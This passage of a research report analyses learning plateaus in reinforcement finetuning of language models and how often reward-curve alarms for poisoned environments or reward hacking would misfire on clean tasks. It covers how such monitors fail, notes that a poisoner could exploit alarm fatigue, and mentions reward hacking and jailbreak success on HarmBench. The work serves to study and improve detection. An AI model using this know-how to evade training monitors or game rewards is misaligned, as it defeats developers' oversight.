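Part of the simple result for a single logit also holds for language models, whose tasks share billions of parameters. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small. The paper also explains why Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't fix the problem. Adam rescales the update for the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes very little compared with the others.

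Sharing can make a plateau longer. In the smallest example that Schaul and colleagues analyse, two tasks share a parameter that pushes them in opposite directions. If their pass rates are J₁ and J₂, the first grows at the rate

2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

Suppose the first task has a pass rate of 0.01 and the second has a pass rate of 0.1. The first term is then about 0.0002 and the second term about 0.0009, so the harder task gets worse while the easier one improves. The interference fades once the model has mastered the easier task, but the harder task then starts from an even lower pass rate. When Schaul and colleagues increased the number of competing tasks to eight, the runs went through plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last.

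Sharing can also help. In the multiplication runs by Huang and colleagues, practice on shorter numbers led to progress on longer ones. Their theory explains why this help sometimes comes smoothly and sometimes only after a long delay.

### When easier tasks unlock harder ones

Huang and colleagues study tasks that consist of many small steps. In each task, the model gets a starting state and a list of L instructions, and must report the state that results from carrying out all of them in order. For example, it might track a deck of cards through a list of shuffles. The reward is 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise.

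The theory studies a single-layer transformer. One part of it applies an instruction to a state. Pretraining has already perfected this part, and it stays fixed, so reinforcement learning only has to train the attention to look up the right instruction at each step. At first the attention is spread evenly over the list of instructions, so on long lists the model does no better than chance, which is 1/d for d possible states.

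Let Δ be the probability that the model gets a single step right, minus the probability that it picks any one unrelated state. Under the paper's conditions, the reward on a task of length L is approximately

1/d + Δ^L

and the learning signal from that task is proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ). Raising Δ to the power L hides a great deal of progress. Ignoring the chance term:

| Step margin Δ | Reward when L = 5 | Reward when L = 50 |
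|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.00001 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Going from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the shortfall at each step but barely changes the reward on the long task. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 raises that reward from 8% to 61%. The table overstates the reward on long tasks because it uses the same Δ for both lengths. In the theory, Δ is lower on a long list at the same stage of training because attention has more instructions to choose from.

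The theorems concern a pool that mixes several lengths, each R times the one before. For each length, Huang and colleagues count reward as visible when the mean reward first reaches 0.01, and the length as mastered when the mean reward first reaches 0.99. The plateau is the time between mastery of one length and visible reward on the next.

If the gaps between lengths are large (Theorem 5.1), the plateau lasts about

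(L_max / η) · d^(C − 1)

where L_max is the greatest length in the pool, η is the learning rate, and C is a constant that describes how strongly the pretrained part responds to the right instruction. It is also the length of the easiest tasks. Once reward is visible, the model masters a task of length L within about (L_max / η) · L. Both expressions leave out logarithmic factors. Since L is smaller than d, the plateau is far longer than the rise whenever d is large.

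If the gaps are small, with R at least 2 but bounded (Theorem 5.2), the plateau lasts at most about

(L_max / η) · d^(CR/(C + R) − 1)

and the limit on the rise is the same as before. Suppose C is 10. With large gaps the plateau grows like d to the power 9. When each length is twice the previous one, it grows no faster than d to the power 0.67, and with a ratio of 5 no faster than d to the power 2.3. A developer could therefore remove most of a plateau by adding tasks of intermediate length, without changing the hard tasks at all.

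A hard task stays near zero at first because the model learns almost nothing from its rewards. The few successes are mostly lucky guesses, where the model made mistakes along the way but still ended in the right state. The remaining errors on easier tasks are what sharpen the attention. If the next length is only a little harder, it starts to produce a useful signal while the model is still making errors on the previous one. If it is much harder, the model first has to become almost perfect on the easier tasks, and by then it makes so few errors that the attention improves extremely slowly. A developer who retires tasks once the model has mastered them might cut off even this weak signal, though the paper does not test that.

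### How far the theorems reach

The theory's assumptions exclude most of what happens in a real run. Real models have many layers, and training changes their basic skills as well as how they combine them. The theory uses exact average gradients and basic policy-gradient training, so it leaves out GRPO's normalisation and the sampling noise from small groups of attempts. The instructions must come from a particular kind of mathematical group, in which following them in the wrong order almost never gives the right final state. Tasks differ only in length, whereas a hard real task may need rare knowledge or a search among several plans. The results also describe how times scale as d becomes very large, so they can't predict the step at which success on a given task will rise.

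Huang and colleagues' small-scale experiments support part of the theory. When the pool contained tasks of 5, 15 and 45 steps, progress on each length carried over to the next. When it contained only 5-step and 35-step tasks, reward on the 35-step tasks stayed near zero through the end of training. That run shows the plateau but not the jump that should eventually follow it.

A second proof, for a different task, also shows that learning hard tasks can depend on easier ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle with two separate chains of n points each. The model gets a starting point and has to find the end of the chain that point is on. If a fixed share of the examples start close to the end, a one-layer model learns to follow the chain in a time that grows roughly with n². If every example starts at least a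 fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

The plateau in this puzzle would be near one half, not zero, because a model that wanders at random reaches the right end about half the time. In the one-logit model, learning is fastest at a pass rate of one half. The rewards in this puzzle vary just as much, but they depend on luck and so carry almost no information about which steps were good. A plateau alarm built on the assumption that only near-zero rewards are hard to learn from would have the wrong baseline for such a task.

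Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations. When every training problem was at difficulty 15, the model reached 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that difficulty. With an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15, it reached 96.2%. It still reached 91.6% with a mix from 1 to 10, which included no problems at the tested difficulty. The training loss in the run with only difficulty-15 problems had levelled off, so a slightly longer run would probably not have closed the gap.

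### What a flat reward curve can hide

The one-logit task that starts at 0.001 under the basic method has a pass rate of only 0.01 after about 900 of the 1,013 units, so most groups of eight would still contain no successes. Its logit has by then moved a third of the way to zero, but a developer looking at the last few visits would probably see only zeros. As with HAS, the plateau and own-history alarms could both fire on this task, even though its pass rate eventually rises as fast as any other task's.

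More attempts can reveal this kind of progress. Chakma and colleagues gave their model 256 attempts at each of the 156 prompts labeled "unlearnable", before training and again at step 120. The mean pass rate rose by 0.12 to 0.13 in every run. This takes a lot of compute, and it works only if the pass rate has started to move. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, the model's attention can improve for a long time on easier tasks while the reward on a harder one stays at chance. During that time, extra attempts at the harder task would show little, however many were made.

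Other signals from the same rollouts might show which prompts the model will soon solve. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on a fixed set of 1,024 prompts and looked at prompts it had not yet solved. They measured how uncertain the model was about each next word, and compared the first fifth of each failed answer with the whole answer. Failed answers to prompts that the model soon solved tended to have more of their uncertainty near the beginning than other failed answers did. Both groups had zero reward, so no one could have told them apart from a reward curve.

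Early uncertainty may mark prompts that the model can already solve occasionally, rather than prompts on which it is improving. In one set of repeated runs, an average of 120 training prompts went from no successes in 64 attempts to at least one, but 116 went from at least one to none. Many of these changes could be chance, since a prompt with a constant pass rate of 1/64 would show no successes 37% of the time. Identifying either kind of prompt could help a developer set a better limit for a plateau alarm, but the results so far cover only a few steps of training and don't show how far ahead early uncertainty could predict a jump.

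## How widely do learning times differ between tasks and between runs?

If each task improved only through its own successes, the time before its reward rose sharply would be roughly proportional to 1/p0, where p0 is the task's initial pass rate. The spread of learning times would then depend mainly on how many tasks have very small p0. Researchers have measured the spread of pass rates, but they did so to find out how much a model gains from repeated attempts at a benchmark without further training.

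### Failures that fade slowly

A model that solves a task with probability p fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. The average of this probability over a benchmark can fall much more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 attempts by small open Pythia models at each of 128 competition mathematics problems. The chance of repeated failure fell exponentially on every problem, but the benchmark average followed a power law in k.

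They proved that the spread of difficulty explains this. Suppose the density of single-attempt success rates near zero is about C·p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. For large k, the share of tasks that fail all k attempts is then about

C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a constant here. (The theorem itself uses the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which almost equals the share of failures when failures are rare.) The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law with exponent b implies a density that behaves like p^(b−1) near zero.

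After k attempts, most of the unsolved tasks have a success rate below about 1/k. If b is 1, the density of success rates is flat near zero, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved. If b is less than 1, the density rises as the success rate approaches zero, so more tasks are very hard and extra attempts help less.

Published estimates of b are well below 1. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) reports a typical value of about 0.35 for several models on coding and mathematics. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for short Python problems (HumanEval) and for real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite), where each attempt was a full run of a coding agent. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates b for a newer model on SWE-bench Verified, another set of real bugs.

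| Model and benchmark | Source | Exponent b | Share of failures left after 10 times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, MATH | Schaeffer and colleagues | 0.194 | 64% |
| Pythia 12B, MATH | Schaeffer and colleagues | 0.370 | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, HarmBench | Schaeffer and colleagues | 0.256 | 55% |
| GPT-4o Mini, HarmBench | Schaeffer and colleagues | 0.492 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | Meir and colleagues | 0.34 | 46% |
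| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | Meir and colleagues | 0.12 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-35B base model, SWE-bench Verified | Decugis and colleagues | 0.39 | 41% |

The last column is 10^(−b). HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and "success" there means that an attack made the model comply.

A power law is not inevitable. Llama 3 8B Instruct showed none on HarmBench, because attackers broke its safeguards on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so no request had a success rate near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers are more likely to report striking patterns. A training pool assembled differently might have a different exponent or no power law.

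Levi points out that correlated attempts could produce a similar curve even if every task were equally hard. Correlation explains the Pythia results poorly, because the attempts there were independent and failure on each problem fell exponentially.

### From success rates to learning times

Neither the work on repeated attempts nor the work on GRPO's learning speed includes a conclusion about the spread of learning times. The inference below combines the two, and nobody has tested it directly.

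Suppose a task's learning time is T = c/p0, as under the basic policy-gradient method. At time t, the tasks still unlearned are those with p0 below c/t. Adding up the density below that point gives

P(T > t) = (C/b) · (c/t)^b

so the share of unlearned tasks falls like t^(−b). This is a heavy tail in the strict sense.

GRPO with very large groups shortens the learning time to about 2/√p0 when p0 is small. The tasks still unlearned at time t are then those with p0 below 4/t², and their share falls as t^(−2b), which is faster but still a power law.

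With real groups of size G, the wait is again roughly proportional to 1/p0 once p0 is far below 1/G, so the exponent returns to b. Groups of eight are already close to this limit at ordinary pass rates. In the one-logit model, cutting p0 from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens the wait from 44 to 387 units, a factor of 8.8. That gives an exponent of about 1.06b, compared with b for a factor of 10 and 2b for a factor of 3.2.

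The next table assumes that 20% of tasks are still unlearned at step 100 and that each law holds from then on.

| Law for the share still unlearned | Step 100 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 20% | 0.00001% | none |
| Power law, exponent 0.70 | 20% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Power law, exponent 0.35 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| Power law, exponent 0.12 | 20% | 15% | 12% |

The mean of a power-law waiting time is infinite if the exponent is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite if it is 2 or less. Every estimate of b above is less than one half, so even 2b is below 1, and both the mean and the variance would be infinite. Any real pool has a hardest task, so its average is finite unless some tasks are impossible. But the average keeps growing as the pool gets bigger, and it depends mostly on a few of the slowest tasks. The median is much more stable. Meir and colleagues show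 that the number of attempts a fixed model needs to solve a randomly chosen problem also has an infinite mean when the exponent is below 1.

A power law also means that the longer a task has gone unlearned, the longer it is likely to stay unlearned, even if nothing is wrong with it. If the exponent is 0.35, half of the tasks still unlearned at step 100 will still be unlearned at about step 725, and half of those unlearned at step 1,000 will still be unlearned at about step 7,250.

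Filtering the pool can make the tail much thinner. Suppose the developer keeps only tasks the model solved at least once in n attempts before training. A task with p0 far below 1/n passes this filter with probability about n·p0, so the density near zero changes from p^(b−1) to p^b, and the tail exponent rises from b to b + 1. With b at 0.35, learning times would then have a finite mean but still an infinite variance. If the developer also kept a fixed fraction of the unsolved tasks, as Sudalairaj and colleagues did when they trained on a tenth of theirs, there would be fewer very slow tasks than without filtering, but the exponent would remain b.

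### When tasks improve together

The derivation's weakest assumption is that the model learns each task independently. Decugis and colleagues trained their Qwen model to fix software bugs and found that most of the improvement came from transfer between tasks. The average pass rate rose from 0.44 to 0.74 on the training tasks and from 0.44 to 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified bugs, which were not in the training set. When training tasks came up for the first time late in the run, the model already did as well on them as on tasks it had practised.

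They describe this with a simple equation for each task's logit:

logit after = Λ + ν · (logit before) + noise

Λ is an improvement that all tasks share. If ν is 1, easy and hard tasks gain equally, apart from noise. If ν is above 1, easy tasks gain more than hard ones.

If all tasks improved together at a steady pace, learning times would not have a heavy tail. Suppose ν is 1, there is no noise, and training doubles every task's odds of success every 50 steps. A task with an initial pass rate of 0.001 needs about ten doublings, or 500 steps, to reach one half. A task that starts a thousand times lower, at one in a million, needs about 20 doublings, or 1,000 steps. Learning time grows with the logarithm of 1/p0, so the share of unlearned tasks falls exponentially even if the initial pass rates follow a power law.

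If shared progress slows down, learning times can become heavy-tailed again. For example, if each doubling of the pass rate takes twice as long as the one before, ten doublings take about a thousand times as long as the first, and the learning time is again proportional to 1/p0. If shared progress stops, tasks below some initial pass rate are never learned.

Progress does slow in real runs, and the hardest tasks seem to improve less. Decugis and colleagues estimated ν at 1.23 for Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Taken literally, this means that the very hardest tasks get worse, because raising a tiny pass rate to the power 1.23 can shrink it by more than Λ increases it. *CurveRL* (2026) has some evidence of this under GRPO. It compared the share of training prompts with at least one success in eight rollouts under GRPO and under two methods that give more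 weight to hard prompts. GRPO's share was consistently lower, and the gap widened after the early phase of training.

A true power law is therefore most plausible for tasks that gain little from practice on other tasks in the pool. The "unlearnable" mathematics problems that Chen and colleagues studied may be an example, because the updates from those problems had little in common with the updates from others. For tasks that share most of their skills, learning times are probably much less spread out than initial pass rates suggest. A histogram of per-task learning times from one long clean run would help settle this, but none appears to have been published.

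### A moving exponent, impossible tasks and short runs

The theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues describes repeated sampling from a fixed model, whereas training changes the success rates and sometimes the exponent, b. Decugis and colleagues found that b fell from 0.39 to 0.34 on SWE-bench Verified after training with Dr. GRPO, but was 0.37 and 0.39 after training with two methods that give more weight to hard prompts. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simple linear model of supervised fine-tuning in which the exponent rises with more training data until it reaches a limit. So the direction of the change seems to depend on the training method. The changes in the software runs are small compared with the differences between benchmarks, so an exponent measured before training could still be a rough guide.

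Some tasks may also have a p0 of exactly zero, for instance because the checker rejects every correct answer. Without partial credit or transfer from other tasks, the share of unlearned tasks would then level off above zero instead of continuing to fall as a power law. Levi's 2024 model allows for this by capping the share of tasks that can ever be solved.

Sampling cannot separate impossible tasks from extremely hard ones. With 10,000 attempts per problem, a problem with a success rate of one in a million will usually show no successes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a problem with no successes has an estimated success rate of zero, where the usual fitted curve has no valid density. Schaeffer and colleagues handle this by counting how many problems fall below the smallest measurable rate and fitting a curve that puts the same share of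 problems below it. This makes good use of the data, but the shape of the curve below that rate is still an assumption.

Training runs cover an even shorter range. In the run by Chakma and colleagues, a typical prompt came up only six or seven times in 120 steps. At the end of a log that short, some tasks would still be near zero, and the developer could not tell whether learning times followed a power law, some other slowly falling curve, or a mixture of ordinary tasks and impossible ones. The recorded learning times always have a finite mean and variance, because none can exceed the length of the run.

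### Jumps are bounded but scores are not

Because a pass rate cannot rise by more than 1, the size of a jump cannot have a heavy tail. Heavy tails can appear in onset times and in scores that divide a rise by the task's own noise, as the own-history alarm does. On a plateau at p0, a pass rate measured from eight rollouts has a standard deviation of √(p0(1 − p0)/8). If the task then jumps to a pass rate of 1, the jump measured in these standard deviations is

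√(8(1 − p0)/p0)

The score is about 10 when p0 is 0.074, 20 when it is 0.02 and 100 when it is 0.0008. The jump is almost the same size in all three cases. The score is much larger for the hardest task only because its plateau was less noisy.

If initial pass rates follow a power law with exponent b, and hard tasks are as likely to jump as easier ones, the share of jumping tasks that score above s falls as s^(−2b). With b at 0.35, doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 would remove only about 37% of the flags on these tasks. If scores were normally distributed, doubling the threshold from 3 to 6 would remove all but about one in a million.

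In practice, the alarm's minimum standard deviation cuts this tail off. A minimum of 0.05 caps every score at 20, so the scores of the hardest tasks cluster near 20.

### Repeated runs of one task

Repeated runs by Chen and colleagues suggest that learning times also differ when the same model trains on the same tasks again. The onset of reward hacking varies between runs too, but neither result gives a distribution of learning times for one clean task.

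The one-logit model can show how much of this spread could come from luck alone. Suppose p0 is far below 1/G and each success multiplies the task's pass rate by a factor f. The average wait for the first success is 1/(G·p0) visits. The next wait is shorter by a factor of f, the one after that by f², and so on. Each wait is roughly exponential, so its standard deviation equals its mean. Adding up the means and the variances gives

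standard deviation / mean = √((f − 1)/(f + 1))

If each success raises the pass rate by 5%, the standard deviation of learning times across runs is about 16% of their mean. If each success doubles the pass rate, the standard deviation is 58% of the mean. It can never exceed 100%, and the tail across runs is exponential. So in this model, luck can make one task's learning time quite unpredictable, but a heavy tail comes only from differences between tasks. Real runs also vary for reasons this model leaves out, such as the order of the data and when the trained model acquires a skill that many tasks need.

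Studies of grokking in supervised learning have many more repeated runs, but they are only an analogy because the plateau is in accuracy on unseen examples rather than in reward. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained a small network 1,000 times to tell whether two numbers are both odd or both even, using the same training examples and different random seeds. After 10,000 passes through the data, 177 runs had an accuracy of at least 95% on unseen examples. The other 823 might or might not have reached that accuracy with more training.

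Of these runs, 105 had a plateau of at least 5,000 passes, a steep rise after it and high final accuracy. Lin and Wang's main analysis uses the first 30. These rules excluded fast learners, gradual learners and runs that were still stuck at the end, so the selected runs should understate the full spread. Learning times still varied so much that Lin and Wang had to rescale each plateau to a common length before comparing the runs. The spread between runs also depends heavily on the task. On a second task, which depends on three hidden digits out of 50, only 24 of 508 runs met a stricter version of the rules. On a third, addition with remainders, all 16 runs showed clear grokking, so no selection was necessary.

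Lin and Wang also changed one training setting for 500 passes and then restored it. Early in the plateau, these changes moved the eventual rise earlier or later with no consistent relation to their size or direction. Closer to the rise, larger changes caused larger shifts. If RLVR plateaus behave similarly, a small difference early in a run could make its onset times hard to predict from a previous run.

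Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, produced an even wider range in a small linear network. The network learned in about 10 passes from a random start, but took about 5,500 and more than 10,000 from two starting points chosen to trap it in a poor solution. Escape depended on random noise in the updates, and the logarithm of the escape time grew in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, so a modest change in either setting could greatly change the escape time. Because the researchers chose the two slow starting points deliberately, the thousandfold range shows how much a starting point can matter, but not how often ordinary runs differ by that much.

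## How many false alarms can this variation cause?

Nobody has published a false-positive rate for a reward-curve alarm on clean RLVR tasks, so we have to calculate one from assumed figures.

*Bait* reports an early false-positive ratio of up to 75%, which is still the nearest direct measurement. The detector makes most of these mistakes on tasks that the model cannot yet do, which are also a problem for a curve alarm. It mixes deliberately harmful responses in with the model's own and flags the group if the harmful ones score at least as well on average. When the model can't yet do a clean task, both kinds of response score zero, and the tie triggers a flag. These false alarms did little damage because the penalty reverses the sign of a flagged group's rewards, which has no effect when they are all zero. A false alarm would do more damage if the developer responded by stopping the run or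 discarding the environment.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests an agent that looks for the start of reward hacking in training logs. The model hacked the reward in all six runs of the main test, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run. Two other runs in the study, in which no hacking appeared, could have given a first estimate, but the main test leaves them out.

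### An alarm against a task's own past

Take a task with a pass rate of 0.001 and 16 rollouts per visit (both assumed). The standard deviation of the measured pass rate is

√(0.001 × 0.999 / 16) ≈ 0.008

If the pass rate then rises to one half, the new reward is about 63 standard deviations above the old mean, so raising the threshold from 3 to 10, or even to 50, would not prevent the alarm. The own-history alarm therefore flags every task like this that the model learns late, and its false-positive rate is at least the share of such tasks in the clean pool.

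A three-standard-deviation alarm also fires on tasks where nothing has changed. If a task's true pass rate is 0.001, one pass in 16 attempts gives a measured rate of 0.0625, which is almost eight standard deviations above the true rate. The table shows how often chance triggers the alarm on a task with a constant pass rate, assuming the developer knows the true mean and standard deviation. Thirty visits is about as many as a typical HAS task received during its plateau.

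| Constant pass rate | Passes in 16 that trigger the alarm | Chance per visit | Chance over 30 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.6% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.1% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.33% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.03% | 0.8% |

If measured pass rates followed a normal distribution, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.135% per visit and 4% over 30 visits, whatever the pass rate. The actual chance is nearly ten times higher than this for the hardest tasks and lower for tasks of medium difficulty.

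A minimum standard deviation solves only part of the problem. With a minimum of 0.05, the task at 0.001 would trigger the alarm only if it had at least three passes in one visit, which almost never happens by chance. But a rise to one half would still score 10. A minimum of 0.17 would prevent the alarm on that rise, but the alarm could then never fire on a task that started at one half or above, even if somebody had tampered with its checker. The alarm would also still fire on a clean task that went from zero to nearly 1.

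### An alarm for long plateaus

Suppose again that 20% of clean tasks are still unlearned at step 100, and that the plateau alarm flags any task still unlearned at step 1,000. Out of 2,000 clean tasks, it will flag almost none if learning times have an exponential tail, about 80 (4%) if they follow a power law with an exponent of 0.70, and about 180 (9%) if the exponent is 0.35.

Waiting longer helps little. To reduce the false-positive rate to 1%, the developer would have to move the limit to about step 7,200 if the exponent is 0.70, or to about step 520,000 if it is 0.35. Few runs would reach the second limit. Transfer between tasks could make the real tail much thinner, so the larger numbers are probably closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

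### An alarm against the pool

Suppose the pool alarm flags any task whose rise in one window is more than three standard deviations above the pool's mean. How many clean tasks it flags then depends on the distribution of their rises:

| Distribution of clean rises | Share above three standard deviations | Flags among 2,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.135% | 2.7 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance | 0.69% | 14 |
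| Any distribution at all | at most 10% | at most 200 |

The Student t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has heavier tails. It produces five times as many false alarms as a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. It can only be an approximation here, because a pass rate can't rise by more than 1.

The last row comes from Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of a value at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most

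1 / (1 + k²)

With k = 3, this limit is one tenth. A distribution reaches it if nine tasks in ten all rise by the same small amount and the tenth rises by a much larger amount. Clean tasks tend to produce a distribution roughly like this worst case, with most tasks on a plateau or improving slowly while a few jump.

Cantelli's inequality can also give a threshold that is safe for any distribution, but the threshold is very high. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 0.135% would require a threshold of about 27 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the rises were 0.05, a task would have to improve by more than 1.3 to set off the alarm, which is impossible. Calibrating a threshold on clean runs is more practical, but it also has problems.

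The rates above are for a single window. If a run has ten windows and the results are independent, a normal distribution gives a false-positive rate of 1.3% over the whole run, or about 27 false alarms among 2,000 clean tasks. The Student t distribution gives 6.7%, or about 134.

### Two thousand environments

All the numbers in this example are assumed. A developer trains on 2,000 environments, of which 5 are poisoned. During one window, 2% of the clean environments jump by 0.6. The others rise by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

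The 2% who jump, about 40 environments, raise the standard deviation of the clean rises from 0.05 to about 0.096. The mean is about 0.022, so the three-standard-deviation threshold is

0.022 + 3 × 0.096 ≈ 0.31

All 40 jumps are well above this threshold, while an ordinary environment would reach it only if it were six of its own standard deviations above average. The alarm therefore flags about 40 clean environments, where a normal distribution would predict 2.7. Even if it also catches all 5 poisoned environments, its precision is 5 out of 45, or about 11%.

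The usual remedy for outliers is a robust measure of spread, such as the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. Multiplying it by 1.48 gives the standard deviation when the values are normally distributed. In this example the result is about 0.051, close to the spread of the ordinary environments, and the threshold becomes about 0.165. The alarm now flags the same 40 clean jumps and about two ordinary environments. The robust measure can't reduce the number of false alarms because the jumps are real changes in reward, not measurement errors.

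The assumed 2% matters most, and no published study reports the true share for a mixed pool, so the next table varies it. The table assumes that the poisoned environments also jump by 0.6. It includes them when calculating the spread, because a developer who didn't know which environments were poisoned couldn't exclude them.

| Share of clean environments that jump | Clean flags, standard deviation | Precision | Clean flags, median absolute deviation | Precision |
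|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 92% | 2.6 | 66% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 33% | 12 | 29% |
| 2% | 40 | 11% | 42 | 11% |
| 5% | 100 | 5% | 101 | 5% |
| 10% | 0 | no flags | 200 | 2% |

Both alarms work well if no clean environments jump, but when 0.5% of them do, most of the flags are already false. In the last row, the alarm based on the standard deviation doesn't fire at all, because the many jumps increase the standard deviation so much that a rise of 0.6 is no longer three standard deviations above the mean. This happens once about 9% of the clean environments jump in the same window. The developer might take the lack of false alarms for good news, but the alarm would have missed all five poisoned environments. The robust version still flags those five, along with 200 clean ones.

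Repeating the check lowers precision. If a different 2% of the clean environments jump in each of ten windows, the alarm flags about 400 of them over the run, a false-positive rate of 20%. There are still only 5 poisoned environments, so precision falls to just over 1%.

No rule based on the size of the rise could pick out the 5 from the 40, because the example gives all 45 the same rise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a broader limit. It compares two situations with the same model, prompts, checker and training algorithm. The checker accepts only correct answers in one situation, but also accepts some wrong answers in the other. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the prompts, answers, rewards and even gradients have the same distribution in both. Any monitor that uses only this training record must therefore fire equally often in both, so its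 detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

That result means that rewards alone can't show whether a checker is accepting wrong answers. Reward curves might still help detect poison, because an attacker who alters a checker may also alter the curve. Moya and colleagues don't cover that case, since they hold the checker fixed. But an alarm based on the curve has to rely on an outside assumption about how rewards behave on clean tasks, and if those rewards often jump, assuming smooth progress will cause false alarms. Moya and colleagues address the limits of reward data with audits, in which someone determines whether a sample of the accepted answers is correct.

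### When poison is rare

Low precision in the 2,000-environment example has two causes. The alarm flags 2% of clean environments, and there are 399 clean environments for every poisoned one. Let π be the share of environments that are poisoned, r the share of those that the alarm catches (its recall), and f its false-positive rate. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is very small too. People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

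Axelsson then applied the same calculation to software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even if the software catches every intrusion, it needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Better detection raises this share only slightly, from 58% to 66% when recall rises from 70% to 100% at the lower false-positive rate.

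In the 2,000-environment example, π is 0.25%, so five environments are poisoned. If the alarm catches all five, it can raise at most five false alarms in the whole pool for at least half its flags to be real, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.25%. If it catches only three, the limit is three false alarms.

A monitor may be too unreliable even if only half of its alarms are false. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm long before half of its warnings were false. He also mentions old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Similarly, an attacker who poisons an environment could benefit if false alarms have already led the developer to investigate 40 clean ones.

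*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that Axelsson's warning still applies in computer security, and that researchers should analyse false positives as carefully as successful detections. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which studies how security teams suppress false alarms, cites measurements by Yang and colleagues from a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts, about 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to successful attacks. Another 27% corresponded to failed attempts, and 49% had correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate business explanation.

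That last group resembles the clean jumps. An alarm that fires when HAS rewards shoot up correctly detects an unusual change. Measuring the reward more accurately would not prevent the false alarm, because the developer needs to know why the reward rose.

Precision also depends on what the clean cases are like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would rank a random attack above a random clean case about 88% of the time. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks, 7.6% of its alerts were real when 2% of cases were attacks, and 0.4% were real when 0.1% of cases were attacks. These numbers imply a false-positive rate of about 20%, which can't be worked out from the AUROC alone. Three of the detectors also flagged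 "hard negatives", clean cases chosen to be difficult, more often than ordinary clean cases. The paper concludes that the mix of clean cases affects precision as much as the rarity of attacks does.

A reward-curve alarm would be most likely to misfire on clean tasks that the model learns late. An alarm tested on easy tasks that all improved smoothly could have a very low false-positive rate in that test but one many times higher on harder tasks.

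### The nearest tested detector

The evaluator stress tests in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) are the closest thing to a tested alarm for corrupted rewards. Each test changes something that a model might be exploiting and checks whether the model's score stays high. For example, if a simulated robot loses its reward when the physics settings change slightly, it was probably exploiting a bug in the simulation. For text, the test might turn paragraphs into bullet points without changing the meaning.

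The part of the study closest to RLVR covers 15 reinforcement learning environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid mazes. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. A combination of six detectors achieved 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall.

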